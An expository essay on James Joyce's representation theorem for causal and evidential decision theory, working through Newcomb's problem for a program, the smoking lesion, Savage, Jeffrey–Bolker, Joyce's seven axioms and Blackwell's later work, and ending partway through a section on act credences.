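# Joyce's decision theory and agents that can rewrite their own decision procedures

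## What is a decision theory, and what does a representation theorem prove?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on what it ought to choose. In its standard form, a utility measures how much the agent wants each possible outcome, and a probability, also called a credence, measures how strongly it believes each uncertain claim. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent picks an act with the highest expected utility.

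Philosophers disagree about which probabilities belong in the average. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights outcomes by how likely they are given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) weights them by how likely the act is to cause them. In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), the philosopher James Joyce proved that an agent whose beliefs and preferences obey certain axioms will behave as if it maximises expected utility, in either the evidential or the causal sense depending on how one term in the formula is interpreted. The proof assumes that the agent has beliefs about what would be true if it performed each of its acts. This assumption seems mild for a person, but it is less mild for a computer program that can read, copy and replace the code it uses to make decisions.

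### The parts of a decision problem

Joyce builds a decision problem out of propositions, which are claims that are either true or false. Barnett restates the construction in an Oxford philosophy thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. It starts from an algebra of propositions, written Ω, which is a collection that contains the negation of each of its members and the "or" of any list of them. Ω includes three partitions, which are lists of propositions of which exactly one is true. They are the acts the agent can choose, the states outside its control, and the outcomes that acts and states produce together. Each pairing of an act and a state entails exactly one outcome. A credence function gives every proposition in Ω a number between 0 and 1, and a utility function measures how much the agent wants each proposition to be true.

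Barnett points out that rival decision theories disagree about how far the agent's control extends, and so about what may count as a state. The set-up also assumes an idealised agent with unlimited computing power for working out its credences and utilities.

### Newcomb's problem for a program

EDT and CDT recommend different acts in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In a version where the chooser is a program, it faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The program may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already studied the program and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. Whichever act the program performs, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw it, and the program knows all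 this.

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose utility equals dollars and the program's act credences, its probabilities for what it will do, start at one half each. (Some philosophers, including Isaac Levi, deny that a deliberating agent can have act credences.) The program then gives probability 0.495 to one-boxing with a correct prediction, 0.495 to two-boxing with a correct prediction, and 0.005 to each of the two cases where the prediction is wrong.

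Both theories now apply the same formula, which Joyce takes as the common core:

V(A) = the sum, over all states S, of P(S‖A) × u(outcome of A in S)

P(S‖A) is the probability of S supposing A. An agent who supposes a proposition takes it as true for the sake of evaluation, without learning it. Evidential supposition treats A as if the agent had just learned it, which gives the conditional probability P(S|A) = P(S & A)/P(A) when P(A) is above zero. Causal supposition treats A as brought about and holds fixed everything that A does not cause.

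Under evidential supposition, the probability that the predictor foresaw one-boxing, given one-boxing, is 0.495/0.5 = 0.99. Given two-boxing it is 0.01. So for EDT:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

Under causal supposition the prediction is a past event that neither act can touch, so its probability stays at one half on both rows. For CDT:

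- one-boxing: 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500,000
- two-boxing: 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000

The two calculations use the same payoffs, formula and starting credences, and differ only in the conditional belief. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls the choice of perspective from which to evaluate an act "the sole source of their disagreement". On the causal calculation, two-boxing comes out exactly $1,000 ahead however confident the program is that the million is there. On the evidential calculation, one-boxing comes out ahead once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, so the problem arises even with a predictor only slightly better than a coin flip.

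The right answer remains contested. One-boxers point out that they leave with more money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. They argue that, whatever the opaque box contains, an agent who took it alone would have had $1,000 more by taking both, even if the predictor never errs. Joyce wrote in 1999 that a broad though not universal consensus favoured the causal answer. Barnett dissents, arguing that an agent ought to count predictions and simulations of itself as relevant to its choice, and adds that the issue matters more for an AI than for a person, because others may be able to read an AI's source code and run copies of it.

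### Common causes and screening off

The structure of Newcomb's problem also appears in medical cases with no predictor. The standard example is the smoking lesion. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion present from birth causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. To use invented numbers, half of all people have the lesion, and 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. People with the lesion have a 50% chance of cancer, and people without it have none. Someone who knows these figures but not whether they have the lesion should think cancer 40% likely on learning that they smoke, and 10% likely on learning that they do not. If cancer is bad enough, a straightforward application of EDT ranks abstaining above smoking. Under causal supposition, the chance of cancer is 25% either way, so CDT ranks smoking above abstaining for anyone who enjoys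 it.

The lesion is a common cause: it produces both the smoking and the cancer, and so correlates them although neither affects the other. It also screens off smoking from cancer. One fact screens off an event from another if, given that fact, neither event is evidence about the other. In symbols:

P(cancer | lesion & smoking) = P(cancer | lesion)

Among people with the lesion, smokers and abstainers fall ill equally often, and people without it do not fall ill whether or not they smoke. If an agent knew whether it had the lesion, smoking would therefore give it no further evidence about illness, and EDT and CDT would agree. The evidential argument for abstaining depends on the agent not knowing whether it has the lesion, which is the common cause of smoking and illness.

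Causal models turn these ideas into general assumptions. Barnett, following a later paper by Joyce, states two of them. The first, sufficiency, is that whenever two variables are correlated and neither influences the other, some common cause explains the correlation. The second, the causal Markov condition, is that once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects give further evidence about it. In the Newcomb case for a program, the code is an obvious candidate for the common cause, because the predictor studied it and it now produces the act.

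### What a representation theorem gives

So far we have stipulated the credences and utilities. A representation theorem is meant to justify them. Joyce's encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* (2005) lays out the argument in three steps: impose axioms on an agent's preferences, argue that rationality requires those axioms, and prove that any preferences satisfying them match the expected utilities generated by some probability function and some utility function.

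Preferences between lotteries can be used to assign numerical utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday. We can measure the utility of Bangkok by raising the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has utility 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Preferences can also indicate beliefs. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it stays dry evidently thinks rain is more likely.

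Philosophers have used representation theorems both to define credences in terms of preferences and to argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability, two uses that Elliott distinguishes in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*. Joyce also wants them for a more modest purpose, because he thinks that without such a theorem we cannot be sure that a theory's notion of expected utility makes sense or applies widely.

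The theorem does not show that the agent actually holds the probabilities and utilities that represent its preferences. Suppose that past tosses lead someone to believe that a coin has a 40% chance of heads, but confusion about betting gives them preferences that fit a 60% chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that coherent preferences can fit a probability the person does not believe. The theorem also does not describe how the agent decides. Joyce states that expected utility is a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures and that a rational agent need not compute it. Two programs, one multiplying probabilities by utilities and the other looking up answers in a stored list, could have identical preferences and so share a representation. This matters a good deal for an agent that may rewrite itself, because the theorem describes only its preferences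 and not the code it would be rewriting.

### Savage's theorem and its constant acts

Leonard Savage published the best-known representation theorem in 1954. For Savage, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and the agent must rank all such functions. His six axioms include the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome whenever an event E does not occur, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. From preferences between bets, Savage derives an ordering of events by likelihood. Another axiom, which ensures that there are events of arbitrarily small probability, lets him represent that ordering with a unique probability function. He then derives utilities, which are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit.

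This precision requires a ranking that includes constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could perform this act, and it is hard to see why a rational agent should have an opinion of it. Newcomb's table has two states and four payouts, which makes sixteen functions from states to payouts, and the program can perform only two of them. The difficulty may be smaller than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu's *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) obtains essentially Savage's result from just two constant acts.

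A second difficulty is central to the Newcomb dispute. Savage weights outcomes by P(S), the probability of the state without supposing any act. This works only if the states are independent of the acts, which whoever draws up the table has to guarantee beforehand. If the states are "one-boxing predicted" and "two-boxing predicted", each with probability one half, his formula gives 500,000 for one-boxing and 501,000 for two-boxing, which agrees with causal decision theory. If the states are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the same formula gives 990,000 for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing, which agrees with evidential decision theory. Both tables are accurate, and each satisfies a kind of independence, since the acts do not cause the prediction in the first and are not evidence about whether the predictor is right in the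 second. Savage's theory offers no way to choose between the tables.

### Jeffrey and Bolker: acts as propositions

Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), treated acts, states and outcomes all as propositions rather than as different kinds of object. In his theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. To prefer X to Y is to prefer learning that X is true to learning that Y is. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that proposition. For an act, this is the EDT formula. The agent ranks only propositions to which it gives a probability above zero, so it needs no preference about combinations it rules out, such as getting soaked in dry weather.

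The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem and presented it to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, the theorem requires preferences to satisfy averaging and impartiality. Averaging means that if X and Y are incompatible, "X or Y" ranks between them. Impartiality is a test for equal probability. If an agent is indifferent between X and Y, and also between "X or Z" and "Y or Z" for some better proposition Z, then X and Y must be equally likely, so the agent should remain indifferent for any other choice of Z. The algebra of propositions must also be atomless, meaning that every proposition in it can be divided into finer ones, for instance by specifying the result of an irrelevant coin toss.

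What the theorem does not deliver is a unique probability function. Take a proposition G with probability 1/2 and desirability 1, and its negation B with probability 1/2 and desirability −1, and let only irrelevant coin tosses divide them further. Now give G probability 3/4 and desirability 1, and B probability 1/4 and desirability −3. The overall average is still zero, and every proposition keeps its place in the ranking. Yet in one description G and B are equally likely, and in the other G is three times as likely as B. The general recipe, as Joyce gives it, takes a constant c and sets

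new prob(X) = prob(X) × (1 + c × des(X))

new des(X) = des(X) × (1 + c)/(1 + c × des(X))

"Des" is desirability, scaled so that a certain truth has desirability zero. The example uses c = 1/2, but any c works if 1 + c × des(X) stays safely above zero for every X. This works because probability times desirability adds up over incompatible propositions, as probability does, so we can add a suitable multiple of it to the probabilities and still represent the same preferences. Bolker explains geometrically in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that the preferences determine a two-dimensional space of measures, and that the probability is unique only if all the positive measures in that space lie along a single line. This happens when desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, a condition Joyce thinks no rational agent should meet.

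Economists, who tend to want beliefs they can infer from choices, have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Joyce instead concludes that preferences were never the only source of facts about belief. If the agent also judges directly which of two propositions is more likely, the surplus disappears. In the example, judging G and B equally likely forces c to be zero. Joyce's axioms, which govern belief and preference together and under suppositions, build on this repair, and he generalises the Jeffrey–Bolker theorem rather than Savage's.

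### Rewriting a decision procedure

A decision procedure is the program or rule that turns an agent's information into an act. An agent rewrites its procedure when it performs an act that replaces this program with another. Joyce's examples concern human choosers, so applying his framework to such an agent is an inference. Suppose that a program expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow and can install new code tonight. To decide whether to install it, the program needs a probability for each outcome supposing that it installs the new code, and another supposing that it keeps the old. Those probabilities depend on what each procedure would do when the boxes appear and on what a predictor would expect it to do. The agent therefore needs a credence in the proposition "My procedure will take both boxes", just as it might have one in a proposition about the weather. Jeffrey's algebra can include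 this proposition. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, favors the Jeffrey–Bolker framework over Savage's partly because it puts an agent's beliefs about its own choices and credences in the same algebra as its beliefs about everything else. Including the proposition doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs about it are coherent, especially when the agent runs on the procedure in question.

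## How does Joyce's theorem use conditional beliefs?

Until 1999, causal decision theory (CDT) had no representation theorem as good as Bolker's for evidential decision theory (EDT). Joyce (1999) provided one in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, the seventh chapter of his book. His axioms govern the beliefs and preferences that an agent holds under suppositions, and his theorem covers both theories. Allan Gibbard and Brad Armendt had already proved theorems for CDT, and Joyce designed much of his own to avoid the faults he found in theirs.

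### Gibbard's and Armendt's theorems

Gibbard's 1984 theorem adds two conditions to Savage's axioms. The first, definiteness of outcome, requires the agent to be certain, for each act and state, how everything it cares about would turn out if it performed that act in that state. The second, instrumental act independence, requires the agent to be certain that the actual state would obtain no matter which act it performed. When both conditions hold, Savage's expected utilities equal the causal expected utilities.

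Instrumental act independence also determines which of the two Newcomb tables in the previous section to use. If a program takes only the opaque box and the predictor is right, the predictor would have been wrong had the program taken both boxes. Whether the predictor is right therefore depends on the act, which rules out the table that uses "the predictor is right" as a state. That leaves the table whose states are the two possible predictions.

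Joyce objects that Gibbard's theorem inherits the problems of Savage's, especially its use of constant acts and its inability to handle "small-world" decisions, which an agent frames in less than full detail. He accepts that Gibbard takes some of the agent's beliefs as given without trying to derive them all from preferences.

In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1986) started instead from Peter Fishburn's 1973 theory of conditional preference. In this theory, an agent ranks an act both by itself and under hypotheses, including the hypothesis that the agent performs the act. With the credences of the previous section, taking both boxes is worth 501,000 without any hypothesis. Under the hypothesis that the program takes both boxes, it is worth only 11,000, because the opaque box is then probably empty. Under the hypothesis that the program takes one box, it is worth 991,000.

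Armendt treats gaps like these as a sign that the agent should use a more suitable list of states. Once the agent has hypothesised a state on the right list, also hypothesising the act doesn't change the act's value. "The opaque box is empty" is such a state, since taking both boxes then yields $1,000 with or without the further hypothesis that the program takes both. If the agent works out an act's value in each such state and weights these values by the states' unconditional probabilities, the result is the causal formula.

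Joyce likes the approach but has trouble seeing where causation enters, since the test mentions only indifference between hypotheses. He also rejects one of Fishburn's axioms, which requires that for any two incompatible hypotheses there be something the agent would prefer under one and something it would prefer under the other. His counterexample pairs the hypothesis that an asteroid will destroy all life in the next five minutes with the hypothesis that the world will enjoy a thousand years of peace and prosperity. Joyce says there is no act that anyone would rather perform under the asteroid hypothesis.

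Armendt's version is a little weaker than this suggests, because any proposition or lottery will do, whether or not the agent can bring it about. But he concedes that the axiom is "a fairly strong structural condition", and Fishburn showed that without it the probabilities and utilities may not be unique. Joyce therefore went back to the version of Bolker's theorem that adds direct judgements of likelihood.

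### Supposition functions

Joyce begins with two rankings of propositions under suppositions. The likelihood ranking compares how likely they are, for example whether X supposing C is at least as likely as Y supposing D. The preference ranking compares how desirable they are in the same way. The suppositions must include every act open to the agent. They also include the trivial supposition, a proposition that is true whatever happens, so ordinary beliefs and desires count as those held under it.

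The likelihood ranking can include judgements such as "The million is more likely to be in the box supposing that I take one box than supposing that I take both." In Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner accepts this judgement and a causal reasoner denies it. One theorem can apply to both because they can state their views in the same vocabulary.

The aim is to represent the likelihood ranking with numbers P(X‖C). Joyce calls P a supposition function if it meets three conditions for every supposition C:

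- P(·‖C) is a probability function, so the ordinary laws of probability hold under the supposition.
- P(C‖C) = 1.
- P(X‖C) is at least P(X & C).

Under the last condition, supposing C can make the possibilities in which C is already true more probable, but never less. The table shows how supposing one-boxing affects the probabilities of the four possible outcomes of Newcomb's problem.

| Outcome | Before supposing | Evidential supposition | Causal supposition |
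|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, as predicted | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One-boxing, with two-boxing predicted | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two-boxing, with one-boxing predicted | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxing, as predicted | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Each column adds up to 1, and both kinds of supposition make one-boxing certain. Both also satisfy the last condition, since 0.99 and 0.5 are at least 0.495, and 0.01 and 0.5 are at least 0.005. The calculation for two-boxing is symmetric.

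The table also shows how the two kinds of supposition differ. Both move the 0.5 probability of two-boxing to one-boxing. Evidential supposition divides it between the one-boxing outcomes in their existing ratio of 99 to 1. Causal supposition keeps the prediction fixed, so 0.005 moves to the one-boxing outcome where the predictor expected one-boxing, and 0.495 moves to the one-boxing outcome where the predictor expected two-boxing.

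### Value under a supposition

The preference ranking gets a number too, which Joyce writes V(X‖C), the value of X supposing C:

V(X‖C) = the sum, over all outcomes W, of [P(W & X‖C) / P(X‖C)] × u(W)

Each W combines one act and one state, and u(W) is its utility. The fraction is the probability of W given X, calculated from the agent's beliefs under the supposition. When X is the supposed act, P(X‖C) is 1 and the formula reduces to the one in the previous section.

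The formula also applies to propositions that are not acts. For example, suppose a fair coin unrelated to the boxes is tossed, and X is the proposition "one-boxing was predicted or the coin lands heads". Under the causal supposition of one-boxing, X has probability 0.75, and the cases of X in which the million is there have a total probability of 0.5. So X is worth (0.5/0.75) × 1,000,000, or about 667,000.

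Joyce values propositions as Jeffrey does, as pieces of news, except that the agent receives the news inside a supposition. Joyce holds that all value is news value, for both causal and evidential agents. A causal agent differs only in supposing its acts causally before evaluating the news.

### The seven axioms

Axioms 1 to 3 govern beliefs and desires under a single supposition. Under Axiom 1, supposing something the agent already regards as certain changes neither its beliefs nor its preferences. Under Axiom 2, C is certain when the agent supposes C, so the agent then finds X exactly as likely and as desirable as "X and C".

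Axiom 3 requires an agent to obey the same laws of rationality when it supposes something as when it supposes nothing. Joyce thinks most decision theorists would accept this, whatever laws they favour. His official version of the axiom specifies the laws of comparative probability, the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms for preference (including averaging and impartiality), and a principle that makes the probability and preference rankings fit together. This version also supplies the proof's assumption that propositions have no smallest parts.

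These three axioms allow cycles of preference across suppositions. An agent could have orderly preferences under each supposition and still prefer X supposing C to Y supposing D, Y supposing D to Z supposing E, and Z supposing E to X supposing C. A choice between acts is a comparison across suppositions, so further axioms have to exclude such cycles.

Axiom 4 requires the agent to be able to compare any two likelihoods, even under different suppositions, and these comparisons must be transitive. C supposing C must be exactly as likely as D supposing D, since both are certain. Likelihoods must also add up when W and X are incompatible and so are Y and Z: if W supposing C is at least as likely as Y supposing D, and X supposing C is at least as likely as Z supposing D, then "W or X" supposing C must be at least as likely as "Y or Z" supposing D. Another clause restates the third condition on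 supposition functions. Finally, if X supposing C is more likely than Y supposing D, some part of X must be exactly as likely supposing C as Y is supposing D. This solvability clause excludes infinitely small probabilities.

Axiom 5 does the same for preferences, with its own clauses for transitivity, completeness and solvability. It also requires that the value of a fully described outcome stay the same under any supposition. A million dollars gained by one-boxing is worth the same whether or not the agent supposes that it one-boxes. Supposing an act can still change how likely the outcomes are. A technical clause on separability ensures that real numbers can represent all the values.

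Axiom 6 requires a chain of links between any two suppositions. Joyce calls two suppositions linked when the ranges of values available under them overlap. In Newcomb's problem, the range for one-boxing is 0 to 1,000,000 and the range for two-boxing is 1,000 to 1,001,000, so the two are linked. If one act always pays between $1 and $2 and another always pays between $10 and $20, their ranges do not overlap. The agent's ordinary preferences can still connect them as long as it gives every one of these outcomes some probability, because the trivial supposition then covers the whole range from $1 to $20. Joyce admits that a representation could exist without Axiom 6, but he adopts it "by fiat" because the exceptions would be very odd.

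Axiom 7 ties belief to preference across suppositions. Suppose X1 and X2 are incompatible propositions, and so are Y1 and Y2. The agent is indifferent between X1 supposing C and Y1 supposing D, and also between X2 supposing C and Y2 supposing D, but prefers the first pair to the second. Joyce calls this a test configuration. If X2 supposing C and Y2 supposing D are equally likely, the agent must weakly prefer "X1 or X2" supposing C to "Y1 or Y2" supposing D exactly when X1 supposing C is at least as likely as Y1 supposing D. The agent's preference between the two disjunctions therefore depends only on which one gives the better outcome a larger share of its probability.

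### How the proof works

Joyce's Theorem 7.4 states that if an agent's two rankings satisfy Axioms 1 to 7, then a supposition function P represents the likelihood ranking and a value function V of the form above represents the preference ranking. P is unique, and V is unique once we choose a zero and a unit, as with ordinary utilities.

Joyce first uses Axioms 1 to 3 to apply the strengthened Bolker theorem separately to the agent's rankings under each supposition (C, D, and so on). Each application yields one probability function and one scale of value, whose zero and unit are arbitrary.

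Joyce next shows that the separate probabilities can be compared. Under each supposition, he divides the possibilities into n equally likely parts. Each part has probability 1/n, but this alone doesn't show that the agent regards a part under C as exactly as likely as a part under D. If it found the parts under one supposition more likely, adding up all n of them would make a certainty under that supposition more likely than a certainty under the other, which Axiom 4 forbids. So the parts under C and D are equally likely, and since n can be as large as we like, they can be used to compare any two likelihoods.

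The scales of value take more work. The situation resembles two thermometers with different zeros and degrees. If we know the readings of both at the freezing point and the boiling point of water, we can convert one scale into the other. A test configuration supplies the two fixed points, and Joyce proves that any two linked suppositions have one. He then looks for constants that convert every V(·‖C) into a × V(·‖C) + b, so that all comparisons come out right:

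a_D = a_C × [V(X1‖C) − V(X2‖C)] / [V(Y1‖D) − V(Y2‖D)]

b_D = a_C × V(X1‖C) − a_D × V(Y1‖D) + b_C

Suppose that X1 and X2 have values 10 and 2 on the scale for C, and that the propositions matched with them, Y1 and Y2, have values 1 and 0 on the scale for D. If we keep the scale for C unchanged, then a_C = 1 and b_C = 0, so a_D = (10 − 2)/(1 − 0) = 8 and b_D = 10 − 8 × 1 + 0 = 2. A value v on the scale for D becomes 8v + 2, which gives Y1 and Y2 the same values as X1 and X2, 10 and 2.

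Two thermometers can agree at freezing and boiling but disagree in between if one has unevenly spaced marks. Joyce therefore has to show that the conversion also gets every other comparison right. Let X1 and X2 be equally likely supposing C, so that "X1 or X2" is worth 6. Let Y1 and Y2 be equally likely supposing D, so that "Y1 or Y2" is worth 0.5, which converts to 8 × 0.5 + 2 = 6. The agent should therefore be indifferent between "X1 or X2" and "Y1 or Y2", and Axiom 7 guarantees that it is.

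The general argument follows the same pattern. For any proposition that the agent ranks between the fixed points, Joyce finds a part of X1 and a part of X2 that together have the same value as the proposition, and he does the same with Y1 and Y2 under D. If one pair is more probable, he shrinks it without changing its value until the two are equally probable. By Axiom 7, which pair is more valuable then depends on which contains the larger share of the good proposition. Similar arguments cover propositions that the agent ranks above or below both fixed points.

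A supposition that does not overlap with C can be converted to the units of C through one that has already been converted. For example, suppose that E overlaps with D but not with C, and that the agent matches 4 and 0 on the scale for E with 3 and 1 on the original scale for D. Those two values for D are 26 and 10 in the units of C, so a_E = (26 − 10)/(4 − 0) = 4 and b_E = 26 − 4 × 4 = 10. An outcome worth 2 on the scale for E is therefore worth 4 × 2 + 10 = 18 in the units of C, although the agent may never have compared the two directly through a test configuration. Axiom 6 ensures that some chain of conversions reaches every supposition.

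### From the theorem to EDT and CDT

The seven axioms don't determine which kind of supposition the agent uses, so a defender of EDT has to add a condition on the likelihood ranking. In effect, supposing C must not change the relative likelihoods of the different ways C could be true, such as the 99 to 1 ratio in the table. When C has a probability above zero, this makes P(X‖C) equal to the conditional probability P(X|C). More generally, it makes P a Rényi–Popper measure, a kind of conditional probability that can be defined even when C has probability zero, as when C is an act the agent is certain not to perform.

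Joyce lets defenders of CDT choose which conditions to add to capture causal belief. One natural candidate links suppositions to conditionals. It assumes that for every C and X, either X would be true if C were, or X would be false if C were. The agent should then consider X supposing C at least as likely as Y supposing D exactly when she is at least as confident that X would be true if C were as that Y would be true if D were. Philosophers with a fuller account of causation can impose stronger conditions.

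A common way to meet such conditions is imaging, which David Lewis introduced and Peter Gärdenfors generalised. A possible world is a complete way the world might be, and the agent gives each one a probability. To suppose C, the agent takes each world in which C is false and moves its probability to the world that would have obtained if C had been true. The causal column of the table is an example. In Gärdenfors's version, the probability can spread over several worlds, which allows for acts with effects that depend on chance.

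Causal supposition can change the probabilities of the states. Blackwell (2023), in *Representing Suppositional Decision Theories with Sets of Desirable Gambles*, gives an example from Joyce. A man in a rough neighbourhood offers to "protect" a parked car for $10, and replacing a broken windshield costs $400. In Blackwell's numbers, the windshield has a 10% chance of breaking if the driver pays and a 90% chance if not. Paying costs $50 on average (the $10 fee plus a tenth of $400), and refusing costs $360. The payment affects what the man does, so evidential and causal supposition give the same probabilities, and paying is better under both. Someone who ignored the effect of the act would refuse, since refusing saves $10 whether or not the windshield breaks.

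In Newcomb's problem, the axioms' conditions on supposition functions require only that the probability of a one-boxing prediction lie between 0.495 and 0.995 supposing one-boxing, and between 0.005 and 0.505 supposing two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001. EDT uses 0.99 and 0.01, and CDT uses 0.5 and 0.5. A rule that used 0.75 and 0.25 would be neither EDT nor CDT, but it would satisfy the theorem just as well. The theorem therefore gives CDT as good a foundation as EDT, but no reason to prefer either.

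Joyce's theorem adds more to CDT than to EDT. Joyce grants that it adds nothing new to EDT in its standard form, because when supposing C amounts to ordinary conditioning, the value of X supposing C is the value of "X and C", which Bolker's theorem already covered. EDT benefits only when the supposition has probability zero.

### Completeness and endless divisibility

Two of the theorem's assumptions go beyond what expected utility itself requires of an agent. Completeness requires the agent to compare every pair of propositions under every pair of suppositions, and no real agent has so many opinions. The proof also needs an atomless algebra (one without smallest propositions), as Bolker's proof did.

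Newcomb's problem shows why the proof needs atomlessness. If the only outcomes are the four combinations of choice and prediction, two remain possible on the supposition that the agent one-boxes. An evidential reasoner then judges a one-boxing prediction more likely than a two-boxing prediction, but that judgement is compatible with a probability of 0.6 as well as 0.99. The reasoner's preferences don't determine the probability either. The reasoner would most like to learn that the million is there and least like to learn that the box is empty, with one-boxing itself in between, and this ordering holds for any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

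To make the probability unique, we have to add a continuous random variable, such as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 that has no bearing on the boxes. The agent can then judge that, supposing one-boxing, a one-boxing prediction is exactly as likely as the random number being below 0.99. The random number also provides the finer propositions the proof needs to shrink one proposition to match another. Joyce calls combinations of an act and a state "atomic", although his algebra has no smallest propositions. This is consistent if "atomic" means that each combination settles everything the agent cares about, since the random number divides it into parts that the agent values equally.

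Joyce does not claim that real agents meet these requirements. He assumes completeness for the sake of the proof and notes that a full account should do without it. He thinks rationality requires only that an agent's actual opinions be extendible, meaning the agent could fill them in to form a complete, atomless ranking that obeys the axioms. Armendt had similarly said that the richness conditions in his own theory are best read as describing a structure into which rational preferences should fit. According to Joyce, constant acts and Fishburn's axiom fail even this weaker test, because filling in an agent's opinions will not supply an act that makes the asteroid preferable.

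This reading makes the theorem more believable but limits what its uniqueness result shows about the agent. An agent may have judged only that, supposing it one-boxes, a one-boxing prediction is more likely than not. It can then extend its opinions by setting that probability to 0.6 or to 0.99. The completed ranking has a unique probability function, but many such functions may fit the agent's actual opinions. Joyce does not discuss programs, but a program with finite memory can store only finitely many distinct propositions, and its random number generator has only finitely many outputs, so it too could satisfy the axioms only in the extended sense.

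### Blackwell on imprecise suppositions

Later work covers agents that have no precise probabilities. Blackwell represents such an agent with a set of probability functions and lets it prefer one act to another when every function in the set gives the first a higher suppositional value. This rule is often enough to determine a choice in Newcomb's problem. A causal agent with no idea how likely the opaque box is to contain the million still prefers two-boxing, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every probability from 0 to 1.

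Blackwell defines supposition more loosely than Joyce does. A supposition rule may turn the agent's credences into any probability function that makes the supposed proposition certain. For example, Blackwell's definition allows a rule that, on the supposition that the agent one-boxes, gives a one-boxing prediction a probability of 0.2. Joyce's third condition excludes this rule by requiring a probability of at least 0.495 in this case.

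Blackwell also allows for an agent that is unsure which supposition rule to use, for instance because it does not know the causal laws. Such an agent prefers one act to another only if every rule it is considering agrees. If we apply this to Newcomb's problem, an agent that can't decide between evidential and causal supposition has no preference, because the two rules disagree.

To read an agent's choices off the beliefs it has before it supposes anything, we would need to assign each possible world a fixed number for each act, so that the ordinary expected value of those numbers always equals the act's suppositional value. Blackwell proves the central result, that this is possible exactly when the supposition rule is a form of imaging. For causal one-boxing, the number is 1,000,000 in every world where the predictor expected one-boxing and 0 in every other, whichever act the program performs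 there. With the credences in the table, the expected value is 500,000, which equals the suppositional value of one-boxing.

Ordinary conditioning does not pass this test in general. Suppose that on one set of beliefs, one-boxing has probability 0.9 and the box is certain to contain the million if the agent one-boxes, so EDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000. On a second set, one-boxing has probability 0.1 and the box is certain to be empty if the agent one-boxes, so EDT values it at 0. When the two sets of beliefs are averaged, one-boxing has probability 0.5 and one-boxing with the million has probability 0.45, so EDT values one-boxing at 900,000. Any fixed assignment of numbers to worlds would have given the average of the two values, 500,000. The evidential value gives more weight to the beliefs on which one-boxing was more probable, so it depends on the agent's act credences in a way that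 no fixed assignment can reproduce.

Blackwell's second method works for every supposition rule, including conditioning. It builds a new probability function that stores the agent's suppositional beliefs about the states under each act and gives all the acts equal probability. Blackwell calls these act credences "fake" because they encode the theory's recommendations and the agent need not believe them.

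## Can an agent assign probabilities to its own acts while deciding?

In the calculations so far, the program facing Newcomb's problem gave each of its acts a credence of one half. Joyce's theorem requires the agent to have some credence for each act. Acts are propositions in the algebra that the agent ranks, and the trivial supposition includes the agent's ordinary beliefs in that ranking, so the agent must compare the likelihood of "I take one box" with that of every other proposition. If it finds one-boxing as likely as a random number between 0 and 1 falling below 0.3, its act credence for one-boxing is 0.3.

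The more confident an agent is that it will perform an act, the less its beliefs supposing that act can differ from its actual beliefs. The condition that P(X‖C) is at least P(X & C) applies both to X and to its negation, so P(X‖C) must lie between P(X & C) and P(X & C) + 1 − P(C). This range has a width of 1 − P(C). If the program gives one-boxing a credence of 0.5, the range for the probability of the million supposing one-boxing has a width of 0.5. At a credence of 0.9, the width is only 0.1.

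### The theory without act credences

Joyce's axioms show how a theory would work without the trivial supposition, keeping only the agent's beliefs and preferences supposing each act, though Joyce doesn't propose such a theory. Expected utilities would still be defined, because V(A) depends only on probabilities supposing A and on the utilities of outcomes. An evidential program can take it as basic that the million is 99% likely supposing one-boxing and 1% likely supposing two-boxing. A causal program needs only one probability for the million, which is the same supposing either act. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, trace the idea to Frank Ramsey, who held in 1929 that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p.

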